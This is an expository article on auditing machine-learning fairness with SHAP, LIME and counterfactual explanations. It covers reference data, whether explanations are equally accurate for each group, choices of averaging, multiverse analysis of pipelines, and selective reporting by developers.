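Suppose a model starts every score at 0.20. It adds 0.10 for men, 0.20 for married people and 0.01 for each weekly working hour above 40, and it subtracts 0.01 for each hour below 40. Half the population are men, who work 44 hours on average, and 60% of them are married. The other half are women, who work 36 hours on average, and 40% of them are married. A married woman who works 44 hours scores 0.44. The table shows her attributions with three references.

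| | Everyone | Men only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reference | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Sex | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Marital status | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| Working hours | +0.04 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Total | +0.09 | −0.02 | +0.20 |

Compared with everyone, she scores well, mainly because she is married. Compared with men, she scores slightly below average, and sex is the most important feature. Compared with other women, sex has zero attribution, although the model gives every woman 0.10 less than an otherwise identical man. All three columns are correct, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model penalizes women has to include men in the reference.

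The attribution gap for sex between men and women is 0.10 with any of these references, provided the auditor uses the same one for both groups. If the auditor instead compared women with women and men with men, the average attribution of every feature would be zero in both groups. This would remove the gaps the audit is meant to find, even though it might look like a fair way to account for differences between the groups.

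If features interact, the gaps can depend on the choice of reference even when both groups share it. Suppose another model gives everyone a score of 0.20 and adds 0.20 only for married men. With the same marriage rates, men score 0.32 on average and women 0.20. The auditor uses either unmarried or married people as the reference, and half of them are men in each case.

| Reference | Attribution gap, sex | Attribution gap, marital status | Total |
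|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried people | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Married people | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.12 |

Both rows have the same model and score gap, but marital status seems to favour men in one and women in the other. When the reference is married people, unmarried people lose points, and unmarried men lose more because only men get the bonus. An auditor who reports the sign for marital status therefore has to say which reference they used.

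The reference can also reverse a ranking when the model's inputs don't interact. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that adds up four numbers. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, a reference of zeros gives attributions equal to the inputs. With a reference drawn evenly from 0 to 10, the average reference value is 5, so the attributions are about −4, −3, −2 and −1. The fourth number goes from most to least important. Zero seems a natural choice here only because we know how the model works, and for age or income it would represent a person who does not exist.

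### How many reference records are enough

Even after the auditor chooses a population, the software usually uses only a sample of it as reference records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the effect of this sampling from the effect of sampling sets of features. Sampling other sets of features gives a new estimate of the same quantity, while changing the reference records changes the quantity itself. Patel seems to have used the same 40 reference records in every run, which would help explain SHAP's low noise floor. Drawing new records for each run would probably have raised it.

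Laberge and colleagues tested reference samples of different sizes on the Adult dataset. They measured how far the attributions' total was from its correct value, the prediction minus the average prediction for the whole training set. The error fell little beyond about 50 records, and they used 500 to be safe. However, the total can be correct even if individual features have the wrong shares. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) looked at individual features and found that larger samples gave steadier values and rankings, but it covered only one dataset and one neural network.

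The likely error can be estimated for a simple model that scores men 0.10 higher than women, in a population that is two thirds men. A woman's attribution for sex is −0.10 times the share of men in the reference data, or about −0.067. Chance variation in that share gives the attribution a standard deviation of 0.007 with 40 reference records and 0.002 with 500.

This error affects every woman equally, so explaining more women does not average it out, although doing so does average out the noise from sampling sets of features. The error cancels out of the attribution gap unless features interact. A small sample therefore distorts an individual's explanation more than it distorts a comparison between groups.

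Some software saves time by replacing the records with a few averages of similar people. Patel avoided this because his data stored occupations as numbers, and the average of two occupation codes may not match any occupation. The forest would then have made predictions for people with occupations that don't exist.

The 2022 study recommends timing a trial run with 100 records and then using the largest sample that time allows, since computing time grows in proportion to the number of records. It also advises checking that the sample represents the full dataset. This matters most for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 40 contains two of its members on average, and about one sample in eight contains none. If the sample contains none, the attribution for group membership is zero for everyone outside the group, even when the model directly penalizes membership.

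## Are explanations equally accurate for every group?

An attribution gap compares the explanations for two groups, so it is reliable only if the method describes the model about equally well for both. Suppose the true average attribution of marital status is 0.20 for both men and women, but the method recovers 90% of it for men and 70% for women. The auditor sees averages of 0.18 and 0.14, a gap of 0.04 that does not exist in the model. The same error can hide a real gap. If the true averages are 0.14 for men and 0.18 for women, the auditor sees 0.126 for both.

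Explaining predictions for more people doesn't solve this problem, because a systematic shortfall for one group remains while the confidence interval around the false gap narrows. The risk depends on the method. LIME fits a straight line to the model, and the line may fit worse in one group. Exact Shapley values don't have this error, but versions that use samples or drop features can.

### Two audits from 2022

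Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets: Adult, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending. They measured fidelity, a simple form of faithfulness. For LIME, fidelity is the share of people for whom its linear model makes the same decision as the original model.

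The worst case was the neural network trained on the law data, where LIME's fidelity for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On Adult, the network's fidelity gap between men and women was 20.6 points. Men seem to have had the worse explanations. The sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below the overall average, a third of the gap, which is what we would expect if that group made up two thirds of the data, as men do.

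Fidelity gaps do not translate directly into errors about fairness. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that

selection-rate gap in the explanations − selection-rate gap in the model = difference between the groups' average errors

where the errors keep their signs. Suppose a model selects 36% of men and 16% of women. If LIME's linear models select 36% of men and 24% of women, their average error is zero for men and +8 points for women, and the gap appears to be 12 points instead of 20. If LIME instead makes many mistakes about women but they cancel out, the gap stays at 20.

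The table shows both quantities for LIME, in percentage points. The figures for the law data are averages over all pairs of five racial groups.

| Dataset | Model | Fidelity gap | Gap in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | Neural network | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Adult (sex) | Logistic regression | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Law (race) | Neural network | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Law (race) | Logistic regression | 1.5 | 1.5 |
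| Intensive care (sex) | Neural network | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Intensive care (sex) | Logistic regression | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (race) | Neural network | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending (race) | Logistic regression | 0.3 | 0.3 |

On the Adult dataset, the neural network had a far larger fidelity gap between groups than the logistic regression, but a smaller gap in average error. An auditor who looked only at fidelity would have worried more about the neural network, even though the logistic regression had the larger error gap.

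SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when the explanation included every feature, because its attributions add up to the prediction whether or not each feature's share is right. When Balagopalan and colleagues kept only some of the features, gaps appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME. So an auditor who stores only each person's top few attributions may introduce a difference between groups that wasn't in the full explanations.

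Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested six explanation methods on German credit, student performance and COMPAS data. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much explanations changed when the input changed slightly and between reruns, and how many features received a noticeable attribution. They repeated the tests on five random splits of the data and compared one group's five averages with the other's.

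Of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, 30 (18.5%) showed a significant disparity between groups. Chance alone would produce about eight, so some are probably real. With only five averages per group, the test could have missed moderate differences.

Not all 30 disparities are errors in the explanations. Eleven are differences in how many features receive a noticeable attribution, and Dai and colleagues point out that a model may really use more features for one group. Two others come from a test that compares an explanation's top five features with the five largest coefficients of a logistic regression. On the German credit data, SHAP and integrated gradients each matched the coefficients better for one sex than for the other. But Shapley values and coefficients measure different things, so a correct Shapley ranking need not match the coefficients.

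### What causes the differences

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to look for causes of these disparities, because they could change one condition at a time. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks and measured LIME's fidelity gap between two groups.

| Condition | Meaning | Largest fidelity gap, points |
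|---|---|---|
| Small sample | One group makes up as little as 5% of the training data | 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | The training data leave out part of one group's range on a feature | 4.5 |
| Omitted variable | The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |
| Concept shift | A feature is related to the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |

Concept shift would occur if, for example, long working hours raised men's incomes more than women's. The 27.6-point gap came from a neural network that did not have group membership as an input. When group membership was included, the gap was 5.9 points. Removing the protected attribute, a common first step against discrimination, could therefore make explanations less equally accurate across groups.

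The logistic regressions had gaps of at most 0.6 points under the same concept shift. They could not represent the complicated relationship in the data, which made them easier for LIME to approximate. Equally accurate explanations may therefore be a sign that the model is too simple for the data.

When the model did not use group membership, the fidelity gap stayed near 0.2 points whether the smaller group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Collecting more records from a minority group may improve the model's predictions for that group without making the explanations of those predictions more accurate.

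Some of these effects reversed on the Adult dataset. The neural network's fidelity gap between men and women was 7.8 points with sex as an input and 6.7 without it. Leaving out nationality also reduced the gap, from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas omitting a relevant variable increased it in the simulation. The simulations show what can cause unequal explanations, but an auditor can't use them to predict which group will have worse explanations in a particular dataset.

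### Gender and language models

Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, found disparities much more often than Dai and colleagues did. They applied six explanation methods to five small language models on three tasks: identifying the gender in a sentence, recognizing stereotypes, and predicting reoffending from COMPAS records written as text. They scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, and complexity. Of 5,040 results, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female inputs, and 54.8% showed a significant difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations.

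The contrast with the 18.5% is partly due to the statistical test. Dai and colleagues compared five averages per group, while Dhaini and colleagues compared the scores of individual sentences. With about 320 test sentences per gender, a difference as small as 0.15 standard deviations is statistically significant.

The choice of task matters too. About 58% of the results come from the gender identification task, in which the model predicts gender itself. Suppose a model learns to answer "female" if it finds female words and "male" otherwise. Removing "she" would change its answer, but removing "he" would not. Faithfulness tests that remove words would then give different scores for male and female sentences even if every explanation were correct.

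This possibility also weakens the conclusion that the explanation methods themselves contribute to the disparities. Dhaini and colleagues drew that conclusion because more than 80% of runs still showed a disparity when they trained models from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences. But a model can learn a one-sided rule from balanced data. Dhaini and colleagues also noticed that different explanation methods often favoured the same gender for a given model, which suggests that the model determines which gender is favoured.

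Disparities were less common on COMPAS, where gender is only one of several inputs, but they were still frequent. They appeared in 63% of runs on the two standard faithfulness measures, which remove whole words, and in fewer than 40% on two gentler versions, which only partly mask each word.

Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer disparities, citing RoBERTa's results on COMPAS among others. However, they report a true-positive rate of 0 and a true-negative rate of 1 for RoBERTa on that dataset, so it apparently gave everyone the same prediction. If so, its few disparities there are not evidence that larger size reduces them.

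The disparities also did not consistently disadvantage one gender. For GPT-2 on the gender task, one faithfulness measure for gradient explanations had an average difference of −0.52 standard deviations, but the standard deviation of that difference across training runs was 3.28. An auditor therefore has to measure explanation quality for the model in use, since another training run may show the opposite disparity.

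### Similar explanations and unequal performance

In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) found that a model's explanations differed little between groups, although the model performed very unequally across them. They trained a neural network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and compared five ethnic groups. The network's sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it detected, was 77% for patients of Indian origin and 54% for Caucasian patients.

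The explanations were heat maps of the areas that influenced each prediction. Djoumessi and Berens averaged the maps within each group and scored how similar the averages were, with 1 meaning identical. Each group's average similarity to the others was 0.89 to 0.92 under one explanation method and 0.85 to 0.88 under another. They conclude that the network relies on broadly similar visual evidence in all five groups.

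The result doesn't show that the explanations were equally accurate. Two groups' maps could be identical and equally wrong about the network. The comparison also included only correctly classified images, but the gap in sensitivity comes from diseased eyes that the network missed. Explanations of those images might have differed much more between groups.

Averaging also hides much of the variation. Under the first method, individual maps had a similarity of only 0.53 to 0.57 to their own group's average. For the mildest stage of disease, the groups' scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.87, a spread of 0.08 instead of 0.03. Asian patients had the lowest score, but they had only about 48 test images at that stage, including the ones the network missed. A small sample makes an average map noisier, which could lower its similarity to the others. Comparing random halves of one group would show how much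 of the spread is noise.

### Attempts to make explanations equally good

Balagopalan and colleagues fitted LIME's linear model twice, giving extra weight in the second round to the cases it got wrong in the first. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of 1 to 2 points remained on Adult. They also fitted decision trees as explanations, using data with equal numbers from each group. This had little effect on the gaps in most datasets and considerably widened one gap in the intensive care data.

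They then changed the models instead of the explanations. Training the law network for demographic parity cut the fidelity gap of its decision-tree explanation from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points on a version of fidelity that compares how the network and the tree rank people. When they reduced the selection-rate gap to about one point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. In another experiment, they kept only features that carried no information about race. Every model then gave all students the same prediction, so the fidelity gaps were zero.

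In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier to focus on the words that human annotators had marked as reasons. They also trained a second network to identify the targeted group from the classifier's internal representation, and penalized the classifier when the second network succeeded. The explanations then matched the annotators' reasons more equally across eight groups, although a stronger penalty reduced accuracy somewhat.

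However, an explanation can match human reasons without being faithful to the model. If a classifier reacts to the word "Muslim" but annotators marked an insult, an explanation that names the insult scores better than one that names "Muslim", even though it hides the bias. Equalizing this score across groups could therefore make an audit less reliable. *GESD*, by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), adds a different goal to training, which is to make explanations equally stable across groups, but a stable explanation can also be wrong.

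Explanations can also differ between groups when a language model turns attributions into prose for the person affected. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions from SHAP values. The prompts included the person's protected attribute, omitted it, or swapped it. False statements were more common for some groups because certain feature values prompted them, and those values were unevenly distributed across groups. Using a more faithful language model removed this disparity. But disclosing the protected attribute also led the models to explain less to some disadvantaged groups or describe them more negatively. Better faithfulness did not fix that, though withholding the attribute mostly did.

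### What to report beside an attribution gap

An auditor should report the explanation method's faithfulness separately for each group, with the number of people and a margin of error. The report should also include each group's average signed error, because the size of the faithfulness gap between groups doesn't determine how much the method distorts the selection-rate gap. The sample should include people the model misclassified, especially if the audit concerns unequal error rates.

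The auditor can also check whether unequal accuracy could explain the attribution gap. Suppose the measured averages are 0.18 for men and 0.14 for women, and the method may recover between 70% and 100% of the true value for each group. The true average is then between 0.18 and 0.26 for men and between 0.14 and 0.20 for women. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which group the feature favours. If the measured average for women were 0.05, the true average would be at most about 0.07, below the minimum of 0.18 for men, so the auditor could conclude that the feature favours men.

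An auditor cannot get these recovery rates from fidelity scores, because a method that reproduces 90% of a model's decisions does not necessarily recover 90% of each attribution. The auditor can estimate the rates by applying the method, with the same people's data, to a substitute model whose attributions can be calculated exactly. The estimate is useful only if the substitute is about as complicated as the real model.

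The auditor can compare the protected attribute's attributions with the effect of switching its recorded value. If the switch changes men's and women's scores by the same amount but the attributions differ by gender, the auditor should check whether the explanations are less accurate for one group before reporting a difference in treatment.

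## Which steps of the pipeline change the verdict most?

Two auditors can use the same data, model and explanation method, get the same explanation for each person, and still reach different verdicts, because they may differ in how they average the explanations, whose predictions they include and which fairness measure they explain. Some of these choices can make a gap disappear or reverse its direction.

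### Signed and absolute averages

Take one feature and one group. Let P be the sum of the feature's positive attributions divided by the number of people in the group, and let N be the same for the negative attributions, ignoring their minus signs. Then

signed average = P − N

absolute average = P + N

Subtracting the women's averages from the men's gives

signed gap = (P for men − P for women) − (N for men − N for women)

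absolute gap = (P for men − P for women) + (N for men − N for women)

Positive and negative attributions within a group can therefore cancel out in a signed average. An absolute average avoids this but loses the direction of the attributions. The example below shows what each average misses.

| Feature | Attribution for men | Attribution for women | Signed gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
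| Sex | +0.06 for all | −0.06 for all | 0.12 | 0 |
| Age | +0.02 for all | +0.12 for half, −0.12 for half | 0.02 | −0.10 |

An auditor who reports only absolute averages would overlook sex, while one who reports only signed averages would overlook how strongly age affects individual women. Reporting both solves this because readers can then calculate P, which is half the sum of the two averages, and N, which is half the result of subtracting the signed average from the absolute one.

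Absolute gaps also depend on group sizes. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to every man's score, and two thirds of the reference data are men, as in Adult. The Shapley value of sex is then +0.033 for men and −0.067 for women. The signed gap is 0.10 whatever the share of men. The absolute gap is −0.033, which suggests that sex matters more for women, but it would be +0.033 if men made up one third of the data and zero if the groups were equal in size.

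### Whose predictions to explain

Explaining a model's decisions only for the people it selects can miss why it rejected others. Suppose a model scores applicants without a career break 0.60 and those with one 0.30, and selects everyone above 0.50. Of 100 men and 100 women, 10 men and 40 women have had a break. The model selects 90 men and 60 women, and career breaks alone cause the 30-point gap in selection rates. The table shows the average Shapley value of the career-break feature, with all 200 applicants as the reference.

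| People explained | Men | Women | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | +0.075 | +0.075 | 0 |
| Rejected | −0.225 | −0.225 | 0 |
| Everyone | +0.045 | −0.045 | 0.09 |

The model rejected everyone who has had a break and selected everyone else. Men and women within each group therefore don't differ in whether they have had a break, so the cause shows up only in the explanations for everyone.

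Counterfactuals for rejected people have the same problem. Removing the break would reverse the decision for every rejected man and every rejected woman, so PreCoF, which compares the share of each group whose decision would change, would give the feature a score of zero. The auditor also has to count the people affected, here 40 women and 10 men.

The choice of cases also changed SHAP's results in the experiments of Papanikou and colleagues. On Adult, SHAP's attribution gap for sex was 0.032 among people the model correctly selected and 0.004 among those it selected by mistake. In the Louisiana data, the gap was larger among people selected by mistake (0.225) than among those correctly selected (0.182). LIME's gap on Adult stayed between 0.131 and 0.132. LIME's default sampling may give nearly everyone the same coefficient for sex, so this stability doesn't show that LIME is more accurate.

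### Which fairness measure to explain

A feature can widen the gap in selection rates while narrowing the gap in true-positive rates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women are high earners, and a developer compares a model without an occupation column to one that has it.

| | Without occupation | With occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 35 | 45 |
| Women selected | 20 | 20 |
| Selection-rate gap | 15 points | 25 points |
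| High-earning men selected | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| High-earning women selected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Gap in true-positive rates | 20 points | 5 points |

Occupation helps the model recognize high earners of both sexes. More of the men are high earners, so the model selects more men, which widens the selection-rate gap by 10 points. But recognition improves more for high-earning women than for high-earning men, which narrows the gap between their recognition rates by 15 points. An auditor who reports that occupation "increases unfairness" has to say by which measure. The studies that disagreed about marital status on the Adult dataset also explained different quantities.

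The choice of fairness measure can determine the verdict even without any explanation. In the California data, the random forest of Papanikou and colleagues had a gap between men and women of 10.8 percentage points in selection rate but 4.0 points in true-positive rate. If the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, the model fails demographic parity but passes equal opportunity.

### Counting changes or measuring distance

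With counterfactuals, the auditor can count the features that have to change or measure how much they have to change, and the two methods can rank groups differently. Suppose a typical rejected woman would be selected if she worked 40 hours a week instead of 38 and had one more year of education, while a typical rejected man would need to work 50 hours instead of 30. She has to change two features and he has to change one. But if the standard deviations are 12 hours and 2.5 years, her total distance in standard deviations is 2/12 + 1/2.5 = 0.57, while his is 20/12 = 1.67.

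Among wrongly rejected people in Louisiana, counterfactuals changed the sex feature slightly more often for women but covered a longer distance for men. Both differences could be due to chance. Encoding also matters because splitting one feature into several columns can raise the count of changes.

### Running every combination

Researchers can compare many choices at once by running every reasonable combination of them and looking at how the results vary. Psychologists developed this method, called multiverse analysis, after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied it to fairness, using census records to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance.

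They varied nine choices, including how to group ages and incomes, whether to remove race or sex, which kind of model to train and where to set the decision cutoff. This gave 61,440 pipelines. For each, they calculated an equalized-odds gap, the largest difference in true-positive or false-positive rates between any two racial groups. The gaps covered the whole possible range from 0 to 1, even among models that performed about equally well.

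They then divided the variation in the gap among the choices. How they split the records into training and test sets accounted for 37.5%, the cutoff for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. Every other choice or interaction accounted for less than 1%.

The split had a surprisingly large effect. The options were to require the training and test sets to have the same proportion of insured people, the same proportion of each racial group, both, or neither. Very small groups may be part of the reason, although the researchers did not test this. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the records. If only one or two of its members are in the test set, its error rate can easily be 0 or 1, which can push the largest gap between groups close to its maximum. Five repetitions with new random seeds gave similar shares, so one unlucky split does not explain the effect.

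Simson and colleagues also kept each model fixed and evaluated it in 28 ways. The evaluations differed in whether they compared White people with everyone else or compared every pair of groups, whether they kept or dropped small groups, and whether they used all the test data or only a part, such as residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, these choices moved the gap by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 0.638 under the original evaluation and 0 under another.

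The most influential step can differ between studies. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) used a multiverse analysis to re-examine research that classified texts, and found that the choice of machine-learning algorithm produced most of the variation.

### Calculating each choice's share

Simson and colleagues estimated the shares by training a second model to predict the gap from the choices. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026), Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues found that this approach can rank the choices wrongly. In their test case, switching either of two choices always changed the result by 5 points, and switching a third changed it by 4, yet the second model ranked the third highest. The first two choices acted only in combination, so each had an average effect of zero.

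Their alternative calculates the shares directly from the results:

share alone = variance of the average results for each option / total variance

share with interactions = average variance when only this choice changes / total variance

The two shares can differ greatly. A reanalysis of whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier examined seven choices. One of them, whether to use the logarithm of the damage a storm caused, had the third-largest share when interactions were counted, but only 0.1% of its influence came from the choice alone.

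### An example with eight pipelines

The two models used earlier to show that importance can mislead make a small multiverse. Model 1 scores people by home ownership, z, and Model 2 by z − 0.6A, where A is the protected attribute. An auditor can explain either model with marginal or conditional Shapley values and compare the groups with signed or absolute averages. These are A's attribution gaps:

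| Shapley version and average | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, signed | 0 | −0.60 |
| Conditional, signed | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Marginal, absolute | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, absolute | 0 | 0 |

The absolute gaps are all zero because the groups are equally large and A's attributions in one group mirror those in the other. The eight gaps have a variance of 0.0571. The average gap is 0.075 for Model 1 and −0.198 for Model 2, and the variance of these two averages is (0.273/2)² = 0.0186. The choice of model alone accounts for 33% of the variance (0.0186/0.0571).

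Suppose the auditor's verdict is that A counts against a group if the gap is larger than 0.05 in either direction. Each choice can be switched in four situations, one for each combination of the other two choices. The last column shows how often the switch changes the verdict.

| Choice | Share alone | Share with interactions | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 33% | 66% | 2 of 4 |
| Shapley version | 14% | 28% | 1 of 4 |
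| Averaging | 7% | 53% | 3 of 4 |

Averaging accounts for the smallest share of the variation on its own, yet it changes the verdict most often. Absolute averages set every gap to zero, so the other two choices matter only when the auditor uses signed averages. The interaction between averaging and the model accounts for 33% of the variation, and the interaction between averaging and the Shapley version accounts for 14%. Together they account for 46% when added before rounding. The two remaining interactions contribute 0.3% each. The shares that include interactions add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice involved.

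These percentages only illustrate the method, because they come from two invented models and depend on which options are on the list. If absolute averages were left off the list, the share due to the model alone would rise from 33% to 70%, and the share due to the Shapley version from 14% to 29%. An auditor of a deployed model also can't choose the model. The audit is supposed to detect the difference between Models 1 and 2, whereas the differences within each column come from the auditor's own decisions.

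A choice can be worrying even if its average share is small. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated 4,096 pipelines that differed in 12 yes-or-no choices. One choice lowered accuracy by 30 points, but only in 32 pipelines. It ranked last by average influence but first by the largest change it could cause. In an audit, the equivalent would be a rare combination of ordinary choices that hides a large gap.

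### Verdicts close to the threshold

Even the way hardware and software carry out a model's calculations can change the verdict. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) varied only this, keeping the models, records, decision thresholds and audit code fixed. They audited models for income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points for gaps between groups.

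Changing only the precision of the arithmetic had little effect. A faster but less precise setting changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another. None of the planned tests changed verdict. When Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent the population, one gap went from 4.999 to 5.01 points and crossed the tolerance.

The compressed formats that companies use to run models cheaply caused larger changes. With 8-bit numbers, a language model that predicts employment selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its selection-rate gap by sex fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. The model now passed, but mainly because it selected more people. When Zhang and Chu made it select as many as before, it failed again. The 8-bit setup also used different software, so the number format may not be the only cause.

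The compressed number formats changed only verdicts whose margin of error included the threshold, so an auditor can tell in advance which verdicts are vulnerable. Across the small language model and two kinds of tabular model, the formats changed 6 of the 17 such verdicts and none of the other 43. For the larger language model, they changed 2 of 5 and none of the other 15. Other steps can change a gap much more, so a verdict that stays the same across number formats may still depend on how the auditor groups people.

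### Measured effects by step

No published study seems to have varied every step from encoding to verdict at once on real data. The effects in the table come from separate studies, including Patel's work on age ranges and Thackshanaramana's comparison of models.

| Step | Change | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit to 8-bit (Zhang and Chu) | Selection-rate gap by sex | 5.7 to 4.2 points |
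| Model | Random forest to XGBoost, Adult (Papanikou and colleagues) | Selection-rate gap by sex | 16.5 to 19.6 points |
| Model | The same | True-positive gap by sex | 9.3 to 19.1 points |
| Features | Sex removed, Adult (Papanikou and colleagues) | Selection-rate gap by sex | 16.5 to 15.2 points |
| Features | Sex removed, Louisiana (Papanikou and colleagues) | Selection-rate gap by sex | 25.6 to 12.9 points |
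| Evaluation | 28 ways to evaluate one model (Simson and colleagues) | Equalized-odds gap by race | Moves at least 90 points for 94.5% of models |
| Encoding | Exact ages to age ranges (Patel) | Rank correlation of SHAP explanations | Median of 0.979 or higher |
| Model | Tree model to logistic regression (Thackshanaramana) | Rank correlation of SHAP explanations | Average of 0.42 |
| Explanation method | LIME or SHAP, Adult (Papanikou and colleagues) | Attribution gap for sex | 0.132 or 0.014 |
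| Cases explained | Correct or mistaken selections, Adult (Papanikou and colleagues) | SHAP attribution gap for sex | 0.032 or 0.004 |
| Allocation rule | Equal surplus or least-squares (Amri-Jouidel and colleagues) | Education's part of the true-positive gap | −7.6 or +3.8 points |

The four results for selection-rate gaps use the same unit, so we can roughly compare them. Changing the number format moved the gap by 1.5 points, changing the model moved it by 3.1 points, and removing the sex variable moved it by 1.3 to 12.7 points. However, the datasets differ, and the Louisiana data shows how much the choice of dataset matters.

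The two rank correlations also use the same measure. Changing the kind of model changed the order of features far more than grouping ages did, partly because grouping affects a single feature, while a new model can use all of them differently.

The remaining rows can't be compared directly with one another. LIME and SHAP attributions have different units, which may explain much of the difference between 0.132 and 0.014. The 90-point changes come from the most extreme pair of racial groups, and some of the groups are tiny, so these changes can't be compared with a 3-point change in a gap between men and women. Neither of the two values for education is statistically significant.

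Averaging and reference data are missing because nobody has published a comparable number for either step. For averaging there is only a chart by Papanikou and colleagues, and for reference data there are only constructed examples. Such examples do show that either step can erase or reverse a result.

The largest reported effects on outcome measures come from choosing which groups and records to compare. For explanations, the kind of model matters more than how one feature is encoded, and the choice of averages can matter more than either.

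### Selective reporting

When many pipelines are defensible, a developer can try several and publish the one with the most convenient result. Simson and colleagues call this fairness hacking when it involves fairness scores. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) studies the same practice applied to explanations.

One study took the most important feature of an ordinary random forest on each of 23 datasets and checked its rank in more accurate models. On about a third of the datasets, the feature fell out of the top three in almost every more accurate model. On another third, it stayed in the top three in every more accurate model the researchers found. A company that wanted to play down a feature could therefore do so easily on some datasets but would have little chance on others.

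The difference depends on how much the features overlap, because a model can switch between overlapping features without losing accuracy. It can't do this if all features are independent. The Adult dataset should be vulnerable because it has many proxies for sex. Sharma and colleagues did not look specifically at protected attributes, and they give no evidence that anyone has manipulated explanations this way in practice. But an auditor can report selectively without bad intentions, by adjusting the pipeline until the explanation looks plausible.

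One remedy is for auditors to fix their choices before seeing any results. Zhang and Chu propose that auditors declare the groups, weights, statistical tests and acceptable numerical settings in advance, then report the range of results across those settings separately from the margin of error due to sampling. For an audit based on explanations, the plan should also name the explanation method, the reference data, the people whose predictions will be explained, the averages to be used and how large a gap must be to count.

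A plan that specifies only absolute averages will miss the direction of every effect. A developer can also undermine a plan by experimenting in private and then "pre-registering" the pipeline that gave the best result. Having an outside auditor write the plan without access to those experiments prevents most of this.

The other remedy, which Sharma and colleagues suggest, is for reviewers to run many plausible pipelines and check where the published explanation falls in the distribution of results. An extreme position in that distribution is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove manipulation, because an unusual pipeline may be justified.

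This need not take much computation. When Simson and colleagues used a random 1% of their 61,440 pipelines, the estimated shares had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set. The small sample identified the few important choices reliably but was poor at ranking the minor ones. A deployed model requires even less computation, since changing the averages or the people included requires no retraining and often no new explanations.
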